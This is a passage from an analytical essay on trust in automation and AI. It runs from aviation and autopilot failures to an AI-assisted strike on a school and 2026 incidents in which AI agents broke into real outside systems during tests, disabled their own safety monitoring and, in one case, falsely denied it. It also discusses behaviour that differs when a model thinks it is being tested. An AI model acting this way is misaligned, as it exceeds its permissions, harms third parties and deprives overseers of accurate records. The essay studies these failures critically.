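All of this is plausible, but the same conditions applied to crews who watched thousands of friendly flights without shooting at them, so the conditions alone cannot explain why this engagement went wrong. The sequence of events also suggests a cause other than trust. The director ordered the launchers made ready, which in automatic mode amounted to an order to fire. Someone who doubted the machine could have made the same mistake by forgetting or misunderstanding the mode.

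Simulator experiments can measure how often people rely on faulty automation, which accidents cannot show. Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment in which 25 pilots received an automated warning of an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, and all of them shut the engine down. The pilots also missed 55% of the automation's other failures, such as wrongly loaded altitudes, and those with more flying experience missed more. This supports the idea that skilled people over-rely on automation. However, shutting down an engine that may be on fire is cautious, and a pilot might do it even while thinking the warning was probably false.

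In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) use civilian examples to warn the armed forces. They describe drivers who slept or looked at their phones while Tesla's Autopilot steered, even though the company told them to watch the road. Autopilot had probably worked well for these drivers before, which is how complacency develops. Crash videos show that some drivers behave this way, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many do, because an uneventful trip with a sleeping driver rarely makes the news.

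Their other example is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed as their pilots struggled against the software, killing everyone on board. According to Christianson and colleagues, the misplaced trust lay with Boeing, which trusted the software because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable, and with the regulator, which trusted Boeing. The new software did a different job from the earlier systems.

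### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent case is from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These are officials' accounts rather than the findings of an inquiry, and the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026), but the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

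Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

An inquiry would have to find out what the system recommended, what the officers saw, and whether they would have chosen differently without it to establish over-reliance. If the intelligence was out of date, analysts working by hand from the same files might have made the same error. The pace of 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, may point to over-reliance, but many teams can work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Outdated intelligence and over-reliance could also both have played a part. A system may correctly match a building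 to outdated records, and a hurried officer may mistake the match for confirmation of the target.

High measured accuracy would have offered little protection against that combination. Testers usually score a system against labels they believe are correct. If the labels and the system's input come from the same old records, the system can match the labels perfectly and still be wrong about what stands there now.

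### Models that their own developers doubt

In most of these cases, people misjudged a machine's competence or knew too little about it. AI company staff know better than anyone how capable their models are, yet some still distrust them.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

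People share responsibility with the models because they made the configuration error and gave the models false information. A model that believes it is in an exercise has some excuse for acting as if nothing real is at stake. Anthropic criticizes the models for carrying on when they had grounds to doubt that it was an exercise.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI had access to the model and its records and could establish what had happened, but said it had no satisfying explanation for why. It said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence.

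It is also unclear how often agents misbehave. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), Fortune counted 19 published cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will also appear to have worse models than one that does neither.

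Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026). Both companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

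The report refers to "many employees" rather than a sample, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But if the report is right, these employees are an exception to the claim that competence drives trust. They accept that the models can do the work but doubt that the models will stay within the limits people set. That concern is closer to moral trust than to performance trust, and greater ability makes a breach of those limits more dangerous.

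### Why an accuracy score would not have revealed this

Some systems fail in deployment because they are inaccurate in ways that better test cases would expose. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. Konaev and colleagues report that the system had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but was poor at handling people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by crossing the road away from a marked crossing or walking beside a bicycle. Developers could have added such people to the simulations, and the system's accuracy score would have fallen.

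The incidents of 2026 are different because the models' fault lay in how they pursued their tasks, rather than in a wrong answer. Accuracy on a hacking exercise is measured by whether the model reaches its target. A model that does so through a stranger's computer scores the same as one that stays inside the exercise, and higher than one that stops because something looks wrong. Likewise, an agent that weakens its monitoring and then completes the assigned task has succeeded by the usual measure.

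Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. The first completes 950, five of them by exceeding its permissions. The second completes 940 and gives up on the five that it could have finished only by doing the same. Their accuracies are 95% and 94%, so a company that chose by accuracy would pick the first agent, even though it exceeded its permissions.

Testers should also count breaches, but this is a separate score and a demanding one to produce. They have to decide in advance what counts as a breach and examine everything the agent did as well as its result. Rare breaches, like rare misidentifications of aircraft, may not show up in a test of ordinary size.

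The tests may not represent real use either. Anthropic's models acted recklessly after people told them that nothing was real, so a model that recognises a test might behave worse in it than it would at work. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking would behave better in the test than at work. Developers need records of what their agents do in ordinary use to tell which is happening, but OpenAI's two cases involved agents that weakened the monitoring that produces such records.
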